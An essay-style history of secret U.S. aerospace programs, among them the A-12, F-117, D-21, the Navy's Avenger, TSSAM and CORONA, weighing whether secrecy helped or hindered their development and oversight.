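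Titanium was scarce, and the industry had not yet learned to control its quality. Lockheed had to reject about 80% of the early deliveries. The supply became reliable only in 1961, after a CIA delegation visited the supplier and told its managers what the project was for. Drills made for aluminum broke on the harder metal, so Lockheed had to devise new ones. Workers built each aircraft more or less by hand.

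Lockheed's engineers never fixed the leaks in the Blackbird's fuel tanks. The aircraft's metal expanded as it heated, so they had to leave gaps in the tanks and fill the gaps with a flexible sealant, which the fuel softened. The first aircraft had 68 leaks when technicians initially filled its tanks. Eventually, pilots took off with only enough fuel to get airborne, refueled from a tanker, and climbed at once to operating height, where the hot metal expanded and closed the gaps.

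Other parts also took patient work. The engines required new lubricants. The wiring insulation turned brittle, and nobody found a better kind during the aircraft's lifetime. The camera photographed through a quartz window that was hundreds of degrees hotter on one side than on the other, and it took three years and $2 million to make one that did not distort the picture.

The engine caused the longest delay. Pratt & Whitney had designed the J58 for the Navy, which lost interest in it, and the CIA wanted it to run faster and hotter than any earlier jet engine. In September 1961 Johnson learned that the engine would be overweight, underpowered and late. Its cost overruns threatened to stop the program until the Navy contributed $38 million. The A-12 made its first flights with weaker engines and did not fly with two J58s until January 1963.

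Then the test pilots found that between Mach 2.4 and 2.8 the aircraft shook so badly that they could hardly fly it. A shock wave at the engine's air inlet was disturbing the flow of air into the engine. McIninch writes that there was "something approaching despair" before the engineers found the answer. After long experiments, they redesigned the inlet around a cone that could slide up to three feet forward or back to hold the shock wave in place.

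### What the A-12 cost and when it was ready

Lockheed had promised the first A-12 for the end of May 1961, but the date slipped to August and then to December. Bissell told Johnson that he trusted this was the last such disappointment "short of a severe earthquake in Burbank." The date slipped again, and the first official flight took place on April 30, 1962. During the delays, the CIA stationed a senior aeronautical engineer at Lockheed to report on the project's progress. Johnson had built the Skunk Works to avoid this kind of supervision, and he lost some of his freedom when he ran late.

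By October 1961 the cost had risen from $96.6 million to $136 million. Managers cut the order from 12 aircraft to 10, for a total of $161.2 million, which raised the price of each from about $8 million to about $16 million. The CIA had expected surprises from titanium, so the contract let it reconsider costs, which it had to do several times. The order must later have grown again, because McIninch counts 11 aircraft on hand at the end of 1964, after two had crashed.

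Flight testing was slow as well. The A-12 reached its design speed in November 1963, but two years after the first flight the whole fleet had spent less than an hour at Mach 3. Carelessness caused some of the later trouble. Workers left nuts, bolts and pens inside the engine housings, and the engines sucked them in. In August 1965 the CIA complained to Johnson about the pace, and he went to the test site to take charge. He blamed about a third of the problems on "bum engineering."

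The aircraft passed its final tests in November 1965, nearly six years after the go-ahead. It had reached Mach 3.29 and 90,000 feet and stayed above Mach 3.2 for 74 minutes. There was another accident in December, when an aircraft crashed just after takeoff because an electrician had connected two gyroscopes the wrong way round. The gyroscopes' manufacturer had warned that this could happen.

McIninch calls the flight-test period remarkably short for an aircraft flying in such new conditions. He may be biased, since he was writing for the CIA about a CIA success, but the open Mach 3 program of the same years took longer.

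By the time the A-12 met its specification, it had lost its original purpose of flying over the Soviet Union. Presidents had been unwilling to send pilots there since the loss of Powers's U-2. The Soviets had also introduced a radar linked to a computer, which could pick out the faint, fast-moving echoes that Rodgers had expected human operators to miss. The A-12 flew a few missions in Asia before the CIA retired it in 1968.

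The Air Force got more from the design. It ordered six of a larger two-seat version, which became the SR-71, in December 1962 and 25 more the following August. The SR-71 flew slightly slower and lower than the A-12 because it carried more equipment. It had an easier start than the A-12, since Lockheed had already worked through most of the titanium and engine problems at the CIA's expense. The Air Force also considered buying up to 100 of an interceptor version, but Lockheed built only three before Defense Secretary Robert McNamara canceled it to save money.

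### Have Blue and the F-117: a calculated shape

Lockheed's engineers had reduced the A-12's radar cross-section by repeatedly adjusting and measuring a model, but for their stealth aircraft of the 1970s they calculated the shape first. In his memoir, Rich gives much of the credit to Denys Overholser, a Lockheed radar specialist who started from a Soviet physicist's published theory of how edges scatter radio waves.

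Overholser treated the aircraft as a set of flat panels. A flat panel reflects radar much as a mirror reflects light, sending most of the energy in one direction, so the designer can tilt it to direct that energy away from the radar. A computer program calculated the whole shape's reflection by adding up what each panel reflected and what the edges scattered. The computers of the time could handle flat surfaces but not smooth curves, which is why the F-117 is faceted like a cut gem.

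The shape solved the radar problem but made the aircraft unstable, so a pilot could fly it only with computers making constant small corrections. Lockheed adapted this control system from the F-16 fighter and also took the engines from existing aircraft.

After winning a competition run by DARPA, Lockheed built two small demonstrators under the name Have Blue. The first flew in December 1977. Both crashed, one in May 1978 and the other in July 1979, and both pilots survived. By November 1978, between the two crashes, the Air Force had seen enough to order the full-size aircraft, the F-117. It first flew in June 1981 and entered service in October 1983.

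Both demonstrators were lost, but they showed that the shape worked in the air and on radar, which is what Lockheed built them to find out. Their loss therefore doesn't count heavily against the program. Testing the shape on two small aircraft was cheaper than testing it on a production fleet.

### Comparison with aircraft outside the secret programs

The closest competitor to the U-2 was the Bell X-16, which the Air Force had already chosen for the same kind of mission. Bell didn't expect to finish a prototype until the spring of 1956, and Johnson had promised to have several U-2s flying by then. But the X-16 was secret too. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that the Air Force's own reconnaissance advisers were annoyed to learn that it had held a closed competition without telling them. Comparing the two projects therefore shows something about Lockheed and Bell but little about the effects of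 secrecy.

The F-104 is a better comparison because Johnson designed it at Lockheed shortly before the U-2 and its existence did not stay secret for long. Its prototype flew in early 1954, within a year of the contract. The U-2 took about eight months from approval to first flight, but it could use much of the F-104's tooling. After its first flight, the F-104 took about four more years to reach squadrons. However, it was a supersonic fighter that the Air Force planned to buy in quantity and give to ordinary pilots, while the CIA needed 20 U-2s and a few hand-picked pilots.

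The obvious comparison for the A-12 is the XB-70, a bomber also designed for Mach 3, which North American Aviation developed in public view. The XB-70 first flew in September 1964, almost seven years after the company won the competition, and reached Mach 3 in October 1965. The A-12 first flew a little over two years after go-ahead and reached Mach 3 in July 1963. Lockheed was much faster, but the XB-70 weighed about five times as much, and the government repeatedly changed its mind about the bomber, ending up with two research aircraft instead of a fleet.

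The stealth program's speed looks less exceptional. Have Blue took about 20 months from contract to first flight, while the prototype of the F-16, a well-publicized fighter, had taken about 22. The F-16 reached its first operational unit a little under seven years after its prototype contract, and the F-117 entered service about seven and a half years after the Have Blue contract. The Air Force was buying far more F-16s, but the F-117 was harder to design, and it isn't clear how to weigh these differences.

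When the panel chose between Lockheed and Convair in 1959, its Air Force members feared that Convair would repeat the cost overruns and delays of its B-58. Convair's new aircraft would have been just as secret as Lockheed's, so the panel evidently thought the choice of company would affect the schedule more than secrecy would. The panel also favored Lockheed on security, because the key people at the Skunk Works already had CIA clearance.

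This kind of comparison cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effects of the other conditions that came with it. The secret projects had Johnson or Rich in charge, a customer who wanted few aircraft, and priority access to scarce supplies, such as the engines diverted to the U-2. The open projects were mostly larger and had to satisfy more users. At most, these cases suggest that secrecy did not make development unusually slow, and they give no good reason to think it made development faster.

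### How much was new

The U-2 was mainly a work of integration, based on familiar principles. Johnson combined a sailplane's wings, an existing engine and parts of a fighter, an idea that took considerable nerve and that nobody else had carried through. In November 1954, Air Force engineers compared the Lockheed, Bell and Fairchild proposals and found the designs aerodynamically similar. Baker's lenses were new engineering, but they used well-understood optics.

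The A-12 required far more invention. Engineers already knew that fast flight heats metal and that shock waves form at an inlet, but they had to find out by experiment how to make an aircraft out of titanium and keep an engine running steadily at Mach 3.2. The delays came from the new technology, namely titanium, the J58 engine and the inlet. The search for a perfect sealant failed, as did the CIA's attempt to hide the aircraft from radar by using electron guns to create a cloud of charged particles in front of it.

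The F-117 falls somewhere between the two. It was a major advance in design but did not require a discovery in physics, because the theory of scattering was already in print. The engines and flight controls came from other aircraft. Lockheed turned the theory into a practical way of calculating a shape, and then made an aircraft of that shape fly.

None of these programs depended on Lockheed discovering new science. Rodgers's idea about radar screens came closest on the A-12, and he worked outside the company. The engineers also knew early on what height, speed, range or radar cross-section they had to achieve, and they could test for it. Exploratory research has no such target. Johnson's team spent years without knowing how to build the A-12's inlet, but they could tell from every test flight whether they had succeeded.

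## What secrecy cost, and what open knowledge supplied

Lockheed shaped the F-117 with a theory from an openly published Soviet book. Its author, Pyotr Ufimtsev, was a Moscow physicist who studied diffraction, the way waves bend and scatter around obstacles. *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (Ufimtsev, 1962) showed how to calculate the radio waves that scatter from metal bodies with sharp edges. Ufimtsev later recalled introducing the theory's name at a national symposium in Gorky the same year (Ufimtsev, 2014). The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division had the book translated in about 1971, judging by the contract number, and left the translation unclassified.

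### Why edges matter

When a radar beam hits an aircraft, the radar picks up only the energy that comes back toward it. Engineers already had two ways of estimating that energy for objects much larger than the radar's wavelength. One of them, geometric optics, treats the beam as rays that bounce off metal as light bounces off a mirror. It predicts that a flat panel tilted away from the radar returns no energy, but a real panel returns some.

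Physical optics comes closer. A radar wave drives electric currents in the metal it strikes, and those currents send out the reflected wave. The method assumes that the current at each illuminated point is what it would be on an endless flat sheet, then adds up the waves from all the points. This works well in the middle of a panel but less well near an edge, where the metal stops and the current behaves differently.

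Ufimtsev calculated a correction for the edges:

scattered wave ≈ wave from the surface currents + wave from the extra currents near the edges

The radar cross-section is proportional to the square of the combined wave's strength. The two parts can reinforce or partly cancel each other, so an engineer has to add them before squaring. The publisher's description, reproduced in Mir Titles' *Method Of Edge Waves In The Physical Theory Of Diffraction* (2022), calls the method a substantial refinement of both older ones. It is still an approximation, and Ufimtsev said in his lecture that methods of this family have limited accuracy but give useful estimates.

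On an ordinary aircraft, the large surfaces usually reflect far more of the radar signal than the edges do. Once a designer tilts every surface away from the radar, the edges produce much of the remaining reflection. Physical optics alone would therefore be least reliable for the shapes that a stealth designer most wants to compare.

### Overholser and Echo

Denys Overholser, who saw how aircraft designers could use the theory, was 36 and mostly designed radomes, the nose cones that cover an aircraft's radar. Rich and Janos write that he found the useful part near the end of a text so dense that hardly anyone else would have finished it. He told Rich that he could now calculate the reflections from a wing's surface and edge and add the two.

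He planned to add up the reflections from thousands of flat triangles, because curved surfaces needed more calculations than a 1975 computer could manage. The designers of the later B-2 bomber had supercomputers and could go back to rounded surfaces.

Overholser asked for six months to write the program, which the team called Echo I. Rich gave him three, and he finished in five weeks with help from Bill Schroeder, a mathematician in his eighties who came out of retirement for the job. Overholser and the designer Dick Scherrer then produced a faceted shape that was nicknamed the Hopeless Diamond because it would have been uncontrollable in flight.

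Rich says the book was nine years old when it was thirteen, and his dates for the spring and summer of 1975 are inconsistent. But Smithsonian magazine describes a Lockheed progress report on stealth dated May 1975, so the work had begun by then. The study was called Project Harvey, after the invisible rabbit in a James Stewart film.

Kelly Johnson favored a different shape, based on the division's own secret work. The D-21, a drone built to photograph China, had the lowest radar cross-section of any Skunk Works aircraft. Its flights convinced him that smoothly blended surfaces gave the best combination of speed and stealth, and he bet Rich a quarter that the drone would beat the diamond. On September 14, 1975, the division tested models of both in a chamber. The diamond's cross-section was about a thousand times smaller, as Overholser had calculated. Johnson's preference wasn't foolish, since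 he wanted speed as well as stealth, but the published theory was a far better guide to radar cross-section than the drone was.

Overholser also benefited from not needing permission to read the book. Under need-to-know rules, someone would have had to decide that a nose cone designer needed a Soviet treatise on diffraction, and he could hardly have made the case for it before reading it.

Defenders of secrecy can argue from the same story that the Soviet Union should not have let Ufimtsev publish. The United States used his theory to get past Soviet air defenses, on which Rich says the Soviets had spent 300 billion rubles, and that was a real loss. But to prevent it, a Soviet censor in 1962 would have had to foresee a weapon more than a decade ahead or hold back a great deal of harmless physics. Soviet engineers could also have used the theory. The CIA looked for a Soviet stealth program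 and found only some early experiments with missiles. American air defenses were so thin that the Soviets had little reason to build an aircraft to evade them.

### The company DARPA did not invite

In the summer of 1975, Rich learned from Warren Gilmour, his expert on Soviet weapons, that DARPA was already paying other companies to design a stealth aircraft. Gilmour had heard it from a friend in the Air Force's Tactical Air Command. According to Rich and Janos, DARPA had invited Northrop, McDonnell Douglas and three more companies, and was giving each a million dollars.

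Rich says nobody had asked Lockheed because the company hadn't built a fighter since the Korean War, and because its work on radar cross-section was so secret that few people in the Air Force or in senior Pentagon jobs knew about it. The Blackbird was about as big as a medium bomber, yet Rich says it looked like a single-engine light plane on radar. The test results belonged to the CIA. DARPA's officials were looking for companies with this kind of experience and didn't know that another part of the government had already paid Lockheed to acquire it.

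Rich asked Johnson, whom the CIA greatly admired, to take a request to the director's office. To Rich's amazement, the agency released the results immediately. Rich sent them to George Heilmeier, the head of DARPA. Heilmeier said he wished he had known sooner, but he had already given out all the money. He offered a token one-dollar contract, which Rich turned down because under any contract the government would have owned Lockheed's equations and shapes. Rich argued until Heilmeier let Lockheed compete without a contract, and the company put in close to a million dollars of its own.

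The following spring Lockheed beat Northrop in the final test, at the White Sands radar range in New Mexico. Overholser said Lockheed's model was ten times less visible than Northrop's. He wasn't neutral, but if he was even roughly right, the government nearly built a much poorer stealth aircraft because one agency's secrecy compartment had kept information from the government's own sponsor of stealth research.

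The CIA's quick consent shows that an agency can give access to compartmented information when someone asks, but the person asking must first know that the information exists. Rich knew about the Blackbird data because he had worked on the aircraft, and about the competition because a friend of Gilmour's was indiscreet. He also had Johnson to plead his case. A company without those advantages might have stayed out of the competition.

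### An outside check, just in time

Have Blue, the pair of stealth demonstrators that Lockheed later built, did not start under the strictest security. When an Air Force adviser accused Lockheed in 1976 of faking its radar results, Rich invited Lindsay Anderson, a radar expert at MIT, to test the model himself.

Anderson arrived with a bag of ball bearings, ranging from the size of a golf ball down to an eighth of an inch across. The team glued each one to the nose of the model and aimed a radar at it. If the model had reflected more than the ball, Anderson could not have measured the ball. He could measure every one, and the readings matched the theoretical values for the balls.

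The suspicion had some basis. Overholser admitted that during the White Sands tests, layers of hot air had once bent the radar beam away from the model and made the result four decibels too good, a factor of about two and a half. The technician didn't notice, and Overholser kept quiet, reasoning that Northrop was probably getting lucky readings too. Rich then asked him for the best result they had, bought ball bearings to match it, and rolled them across generals' desks to show how small the aircraft would look on radar.

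Anderson's test confirmed that the model's cross-section was tiny, so the error did no lasting damage. After he reported to Washington, the Air Force made Have Blue a special access program. From then on, an outside expert would have needed special clearance to check anything.

### Living with the new rules

Johnson advised Rich to have the program reclassified or drop it. He warned that the security would raise costs by 25% and keep people from getting any work done. Rich went ahead, and he and Janos give a long list of what followed.

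The first obstacle was getting security clearances. The Air Force decided which Lockheed employees could join and gave no reasons when it refused someone. A full investigation took around nine months, and the Air Force wanted the two aircraft in fourteen months. Rich complained until it relented. It then required the full investigation only for technicians who needed to know the aircraft's radar cross-section. Twenty specialists got temporary clearances, and many veterans of earlier secret projects got waivers. The delay was smaller than the rules implied because the Skunk Works already employed people the government trusted.

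Other rules slowed the work every day. No engineer or shop worker could be alone in a room with a blueprint, so if one of two machinists went to the toilet, the other had to lock the drawing away until his partner came back. Security officers classified the flight-test crew's coffee mugs, which showed the nose of the aircraft poking out of a cloud, as top secret, and the crew had to keep them in a safe between coffee breaks. In the 1950s, by contrast, Johnson never stamped his papers because he thought nobody would be curious about an unmarked document.

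Secrecy also made it harder to manage several customers at once. The Air Force and the Navy were competing for the same Lockheed workers, and Rich could not discuss this with either of them. The Navy wanted its own stealth project and imposed a security system that Rich considered twice as strict as the Air Force's, with special alarms that cost Lockheed a fortune. Major General Bobby Bond of the Air Force accused Rich of taking good workers off Have Blue for a secret Navy job. Rich denied it, because Bond wasn't cleared to know. Bond then spotted a type of lock that only the Navy used, pounded on the door until it opened, and found several startled naval officers inside. He had to sign a form about what he had seen.

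Security measures grew more disruptive when the F-117 went into production and Rich had to hire people off the street. He wrote that he had to make the operation inefficient on purpose. While new workers waited for clearance, he put them in what he called "ice boxes", remote buildings where they assembled parts that revealed nothing about the aircraft. Most of the new workers had no idea they were making a fighter. Lockheed also redrew plans without the serial numbers to hide how many aircraft it was building, then renumbered the parts when they reached the main assembly line.

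This was internal compartmentalization. On Have Blue, by contrast, designers had spent at least a third of the day on the shop floor. The division adopted this practice when it outgrew the group of people it already knew and trusted.

Security also limited the choice of suppliers. The law required Rich to buy 2% of his materials from minority-owned or disadvantaged businesses, but many of them couldn't meet the security requirements. Once, the F-117's special paint stopped absorbing radar, and the engineers couldn't work out why until one of them called the supplier, DuPont, and learned that it had changed how it made the paint without telling Lockheed. Alan Brown, who managed the program, doesn't blame secrecy. But a supplier that doesn't know what a product is for is unlikely to know which changes matter.

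Some precautions hindered the work less than one might expect. For security reasons, the engineers couldn't launch models from a roof to test how the aircraft would fall in a spin, so they fired them from a giant slingshot inside an assembly building. Rich says this worked perfectly.

### Night flying and uninformed planners

The Air Force based the F-117 at Tonopah, a remote Nevada airfield on which it eventually spent $300 million. Alton Whitley, the first Air Force pilot chosen for the aircraft, remembered starting work two hours after sunset and finishing two hours before sunrise, five nights a week. The pilots slept by day behind blackout curtains. On weekends they flew home to families who didn't know where they had been, kept normal hours for two days, and then switched back to nights. Whitley said this severely strained marriages.

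Secrecy was only partly to blame for that. The F-117 was a night attack aircraft, and its pilots would have had to practice in the dark anyway. But the Air Force also had to hide it from Soviet satellites, so even routine flights waited until after sunset.

Keeping the F-117 secret also limited its use. In April 1986, the squadron was about to leave for a raid on Libya when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger took it off the mission because he didn't want to reveal the aircraft to the Soviets so soon. Rich thought this was a mistake. Weinberger's decision was at least consistent with the reason for the secrecy, since the aircraft could surprise the Soviets only once.

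More seriously, most of the Air Force's own tactical planners didn't know the F-117 existed, so they could not include it in their plans. The Pentagon acknowledged the aircraft in 1988, partly so that it could train with other units. Yet at the start of the 1991 Gulf War, General Charles Horner, who commanded the air operations, had technical data on the aircraft but little experience of using it. He said afterward that he'd had no way of knowing whether he would lose the entire F-117 fleet on the first night.

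### Fewer officials, more auditors

General Larry Welch, later the Air Force's chief of staff, said that classifying the stealth program had cut out the bureaucracy and "made a tremendous difference". Only five people at Tactical Air Command headquarters had clearance for it. Once a month Welch took the decisions that needed approval to William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, who said yes or no.

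Secrecy kept the number of decision-makers in Washington small, but at the Burbank plant it brought in the kind of supervision that Johnson had worked to avoid. A disgruntled employee told congressional staff that the Skunk Works had lost secret documents, and Congress demanded an audit of every classified paper it had. Some were missing because Lockheed had shredded them properly but had not recorded the date. The government withheld 30% of its progress payments on the F-117 until Rich could show that he had fixed the record-keeping. By the end of the project he had nearly forty auditors in the building, checking contracts as well as security, and had doubled his administrative staff to deal with them.

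### What Rich thought it added, and what he would have changed

Rich estimated that classifying a program increases a manufacturer's costs by up to 25%. He doesn't explain how he arrived at this figure. Johnson had given him the same figure as a warning in 1976, so the two estimates probably aren't independent evidence. Rich also had an interest in persuading the government to regulate contractors less.

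Rich put the cost of creating the F-117 at $2.6 billion. If security had added the full 25% estimated, it would have accounted for about $520 million of that. This is an upper limit on one kind of cost. It leaves out whatever the government spent on its own security, as well as losses that arise when, for example, a planner has never heard of the aircraft or a research agency invites the wrong companies.

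It's even harder to say how much security delayed the work. The F-117 first flew almost a year late, but Rich also blamed a cracking tailpipe, a shortage of skilled workers, safety inspections and growing regulation. Security made the labor shortage worse, because new workers had to wait for clearance, but it didn't cause the tailpipe problem.

Rich believed in guarding the perimeter tightly, locking up sensitive material and not letting anyone take papers home, but he complained that officials classified too much and almost never declassified it. He proposed reviewing every secret program every two years, after which the government would either declassify the program or shut it down. He also wanted security restrictions to expire unless someone renewed them, and he objected to officials using secrecy to cover up mistakes or block outside oversight. He thought much of what he had seen classified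 in 1964 was probably not worth knowing by 1994. The technical report on stealth that Lockheed gave DARPA in March 1976 stayed classified for 36 years, during which Rich's rule would have required about eighteen reviews of the program behind it.

### Borrowing without lending

The stealth program took a great deal from open science, and Lockheed gave almost nothing back. Ufimtsev had built on the equations of the physicists James Clerk Maxwell and Arnold Sommerfeld, which had been in print for generations, and Overholser built on Ufimtsev's work. Lockheed's measurements at White Sands put the theory of edge diffraction to an unusually demanding test, but researchers outside the program could not see the results. Northrop's engineers couldn't see them either, since the two companies tested their models on separate days. Some knowledge did spread inside the military. For example, the Air Force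 bought the F-117's automated mission-planning system for all its attack aircraft.

A single secret project can do well on these terms because everyone else keeps publishing. Suppose ten research groups each produce one useful result a year and publish it. If one group stops publishing, it can still use all ten results, while the others can use only nine. If all ten stop, each has only its own. Real results differ in value, and a field's loss depends on how often outsiders would have built on the hidden work, which studies of patents have tried to measure. But one secret group's success doesn't show how the groups would do if they all kept their results secret.

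The F-117 belongs to the first case. A wholly secret field could have produced it as quickly only if someone with American clearance had repeated Ufimtsev's work and someone else had then thought to show it to a nose cone designer.

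## Secret engineering programs that failed, and what a list of successes can prove

The Skunk Works' failures are less famous than its successes. One of the failures, a secret project called Suntan, began while the U-2 was still new. Kelly Johnson wanted the U-2's successor to burn liquid hydrogen, and Ben Rich led the work under him.

### Suntan, the D-21 and DarkStar

A hydrogen-fueled aircraft seemed to offer Johnson very long range, very high altitude and supersonic speed at once (Hankins 2023). Rich recalled that Lockheed developed and built all the components and systems for the aircraft between 1955 and 1958. The first design had two seats, wings like those of the F-104 fighter, and a body 160 feet long and 10 feet across.

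Most of that body was for fuel. A pound of hydrogen holds nearly three times as much energy as a pound of jet fuel but takes up about eleven times as much room, so a tank of hydrogen holds only about a quarter as much energy as the same tank of jet fuel. Hydrogen also boils at −423°F, so it needs bulky insulated tanks, which don't fit inside a thin wing. Rich said the fuel required a long fuselage and left "very little flexibility" in the rest of the design.

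The Air Force wanted more range, but Johnson had no room in the design for more hydrogen. He told the Air Force so, and the project ended before anyone built an aircraft. It probably cost more than $100 million, though Pratt & Whitney's work on the engine later helped the company build hydrogen rockets. An outside expert might have raised the range problem sooner, but secrecy doesn't explain the failure, because Johnson found the problem himself and didn't hide it.

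The D-21, the drone that had convinced Johnson of the value of smoothly blended surfaces, got much further. It was supposed to fly a programmed route over China, return to international airspace, drop its film by parachute and destroy itself. At first it took off on the back of the M-21, a version of the A-12. The first three launches worked, but on the fourth, in July 1966, the drone hit the M-21 and the collision destroyed both aircraft. Roadrunners Internationale, a group of veterans of the Nevada test site, records that both crewmen ejected but one drowned when his pressure suit leaked.

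Lockheed then fitted the drone with a rocket booster and launched it from a B-52 bomber. The tests used up 12 drones between September 1967 and July 1969, according to *Lockheed D-21 Tagboard*. The first drone fell off its pylon before the bomber reached the launch area, but the last two tests succeeded, and the Air Force declared the system ready. It flew four missions over China between November 1969 and March 1971. Two drones disappeared, and the other two completed their flights, but nobody recovered their cameras. The Air Force canceled the program in 1971, after using 21 of the 38 drones Lockheed had built.

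The D-21 was very secret, even by the standards of the A-12. *The D-21 Tagboard*, a history from the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the program, puts the number of people who knew about it at fewer than one hundred. The commander of one recovery aircraft remembered that nobody said the word "Tagboard" and that at first only three crews in the squadron had access. Two of the four missions failed during recovery. The secrecy may have made recoveries harder to practice, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and a collision or a faulty pylon would have been just as likely in an open program.

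The program's sponsors stayed hopeful for a long time. In January 1971, after two missions had produced no photographs, the NRO's director sent the deputy defense secretary a memo about a proposal to arm the drone, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Wanted To Turn Skunk Works’ Mach 3 Capable Recon Drone*.

DarkStar was a stealthy, unmanned reconnaissance aircraft that the Skunk Works built with Boeing for DARPA in the 1990s. It first flew in March 1996 and crashed on its second takeoff a month later, because its designers had misjudged how it would behave on the runway. A modified version flew in 1998, but the Pentagon canceled the program in January 1999. DARPA wanted each aircraft to cost $10 million, which was too little for the performance it expected. Lockheed showed DarkStar to the press in 1995, so we can learn little about secrecy from its failure.

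### The classified aircraft program of 2025

In July 2025 Lockheed Martin (2025) announced a $950 million loss on a classified program in its aeronautics business. It was a *reach-forward loss*, which a company must record in full as soon as it expects a contract to cost more than it will bring in. By the third quarter of 2025, losses on the program had reached $1.8 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Takes Fixed Price, Production Lot Charges on “P958” Program*.

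The company's written announcement didn't mention the Skunk Works, but its executives did. On Lockheed Martin's *LMT Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the speaker introduced the classified program by describing "our mission at Skunk Works". Bloomberg Government's *Lockheed Flags $1.6 Billion in Charges as New CFO Digs Deep* (2025) also reported that the company said the losses involved the division. The Skunk Works' role is therefore reasonably well confirmed, but the identity of the aircraft is still unconfirmed. Defense Daily asked whether it was the SR-72, a long-rumored hypersonic drone, and the company did not return the call.

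Lockheed blamed problems with design, integration and testing. It reviewed its management of the program, then changed its processes and testing approach, which led to new schedule and cost estimates. Such problems are common in difficult aircraft programs, and Lockheed did not attribute them to security in its account.

Lockheed lost so much money because of the kind of contract it had. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed records $1.6B in losses* (2025) describes the program as fixed-price, so the company must pay for overruns. Lockheed Martin's annual report for 2025 calls fixed-price development inherently riskier than work for which the government reimburses costs, because the revenue is fixed while the costs are hard to predict. The U-2 also had a fixed price, but it relied largely on familiar technology. The CIA paid for the overruns on the A-12.

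The publicly reported losses seem to have stopped growing in 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed in July, reported no new charge on the program. The October results from Lockheed Martin (2026) mentioned unfavorable adjustments in aeronautics only for the F-16 and the C-130.

Shareholders have sued Lockheed Martin, alleging that it made misstatements about certain classified programs between January 2024 and July 2025. The company told investors in mid-2026 that it did not expect the cases to do it serious financial harm. Investors have little information about classified programs beyond what the company tells them.

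### The Avenger: who knew, and when

The Navy's A-12 Avenger II was a stealthy attack aircraft for carriers, unrelated to Lockheed's A-12. The Navy ran it as a special access program. In January 1988 it gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas a development contract with a target price of $4.4 billion and a ceiling of $4.8 billion. The companies would have to pay any costs above the ceiling.

By 1990 the aircraft was late, overweight and over budget. The Federation of American Scientists lists delays in the aircraft's electronics and problems with a complex radar. Several official inquiries then tried to establish why Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had learned of the problems so late.

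On March 26, 1990, officials asked Gaylord Christle, a Pentagon cost manager, for an independent analysis of the A-12 program. Within two days he concluded that it was heading for a $1 billion overrun, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. On April 26, a month after this warning, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney testified that the aircraft would fly by early 1991 and that development would stay within the price ceiling. According to *Navy's A-12 Avenger*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, the contractors told the Navy on June 1 that the first flight would slip significantly, that they could not absorb the overrun, and that the aircraft would miss some of its specifications. The Navy's secretary ordered an inquiry on July 9.

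Secrecy made the trouble harder to see. Aviation Week (1990) reported that both the Navy and the Pentagon investigators found cases in which special access rules had hindered or blocked oversight by senior officers and civilians. In one case, the Avenger's office didn't send Navy headquarters the regular performance report that program offices normally sent, because the software for preparing it ran on an outside computer that had no clearance. Headquarters therefore missed a routine warning, though nobody had decided to hide anything from it.

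But Christle had the clearance and the data, and he needed only two days. The main failure came afterward, among people who were allowed to know. The Pentagon's inspector general criticized John Betti, the head of procurement, for trusting the contractors' "general assurances". Betti resigned that December over his failure to warn Cheney, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Official Quits in A-12 Turmoil* (1990), and the Navy removed three officers. Wayne Abba, then the Pentagon's senior analyst of contract performance, calls the revelation only "seemingly sudden" in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026). His account favors the analysts, and he was one of them, but the dates support him.

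Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* lists excessive secrecy as one cause of the program's failure. The other causes it lists are a Navy program manager who kept describing the aircraft as on track, officials reluctant to contradict their superiors, and contractors who underestimated the work. The Navy's investigator, Chester Paul Beach, found that the two companies saw costs and delays growing but did not tell the Navy promptly. These other problems also occur in open programs, although a special access program has fewer outsiders who might notice and complain.

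After Cheney canceled the Avenger in January 1991, the government wanted about $1.35 billion back from the contractors. They replied that they had failed partly because the government had withheld what it had learned about building stealth aircraft in earlier secret programs. If so, the barriers between compartments did much more damage than a missing report. The courts never settled whether secrecy had contributed to the failure, because arguing the point fully would have exposed military secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood before they sued.

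### TSSAM

TSSAM, the Tri-Service Standoff Attack Missile, was a stealthy cruise missile that Northrop began developing in secret in 1986 for the Air Force, the Navy and the Army. By the time the Pentagon canceled it in December 1994, the expected price of each missile had risen from roughly $700,000 to about $2 million. Missiles had failed in flight tests, and the services had cut their orders, which spread the fixed costs over fewer missiles.

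It is harder to tell how much the access limits concealed here than with the Avenger. The Pentagon acknowledged the missile's existence in 1991, yet the program stayed in trouble for three more years. Greater openness evidently came too late to save it or didn't address what was wrong.

Northrop, like the Avenger's builders, had agreed to a fixed price for developing something nobody had built before, and so had Lockheed with its classified aircraft. Such a contract gives a company a motive to bid low and then hope that the next test will go better. Anyone who blames secrecy for these three failures would first have to account for the effects of these contracts.

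### CORONA and the tolerance for failure

CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite program, failed far more often than the Avenger, yet it is now one of the most admired secret programs of the Cold War. The CIA and the Air Force started it in 1958. Richard Bissell, who had run the U-2 project, led the CIA's side. The satellite was to photograph the Soviet Union and drop the film in a capsule, which an aircraft would catch in midair as it parachuted down.

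A dozen CORONA missions failed between early 1959 and the summer of 1960. Rockets failed, film tore, and capsules came down in the wrong place or not at all. Bissell later explained that this was much worse than testing an aircraft, because a test pilot usually comes home and describes what broke, while CORONA's engineers had only a little radio data from a machine they would never see again. They worked through the faults one at a time. For example, when acetate-based film broke in the vacuum of space, they switched to polyester.

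In August 1960 the Corona spy satellite program recovered a capsule with no film in it, and about a week later it recovered one with film. The film from that one capsule covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined.

CORONA fits poorly with Joseph and Poznansky's model, in which a researcher tries a risky idea out of her superior's sight. Eisenhower had approved the program and knew about the failures. The public also knew about them in part, because the government announced the launches as a scientific series called Discoverer, and newspapers reported when they went wrong. The government kept secret that the satellites were meant to carry cameras.

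CORONA survived mostly because the president badly wanted the photographs, especially after the U-2 flights over the Soviet Union stopped. Secrecy probably helped by limiting the number of people who could demand cancellation. Most members of Congress didn't know about the spy satellite, so Congress could hardly hold hearings on whether it was worth the money.

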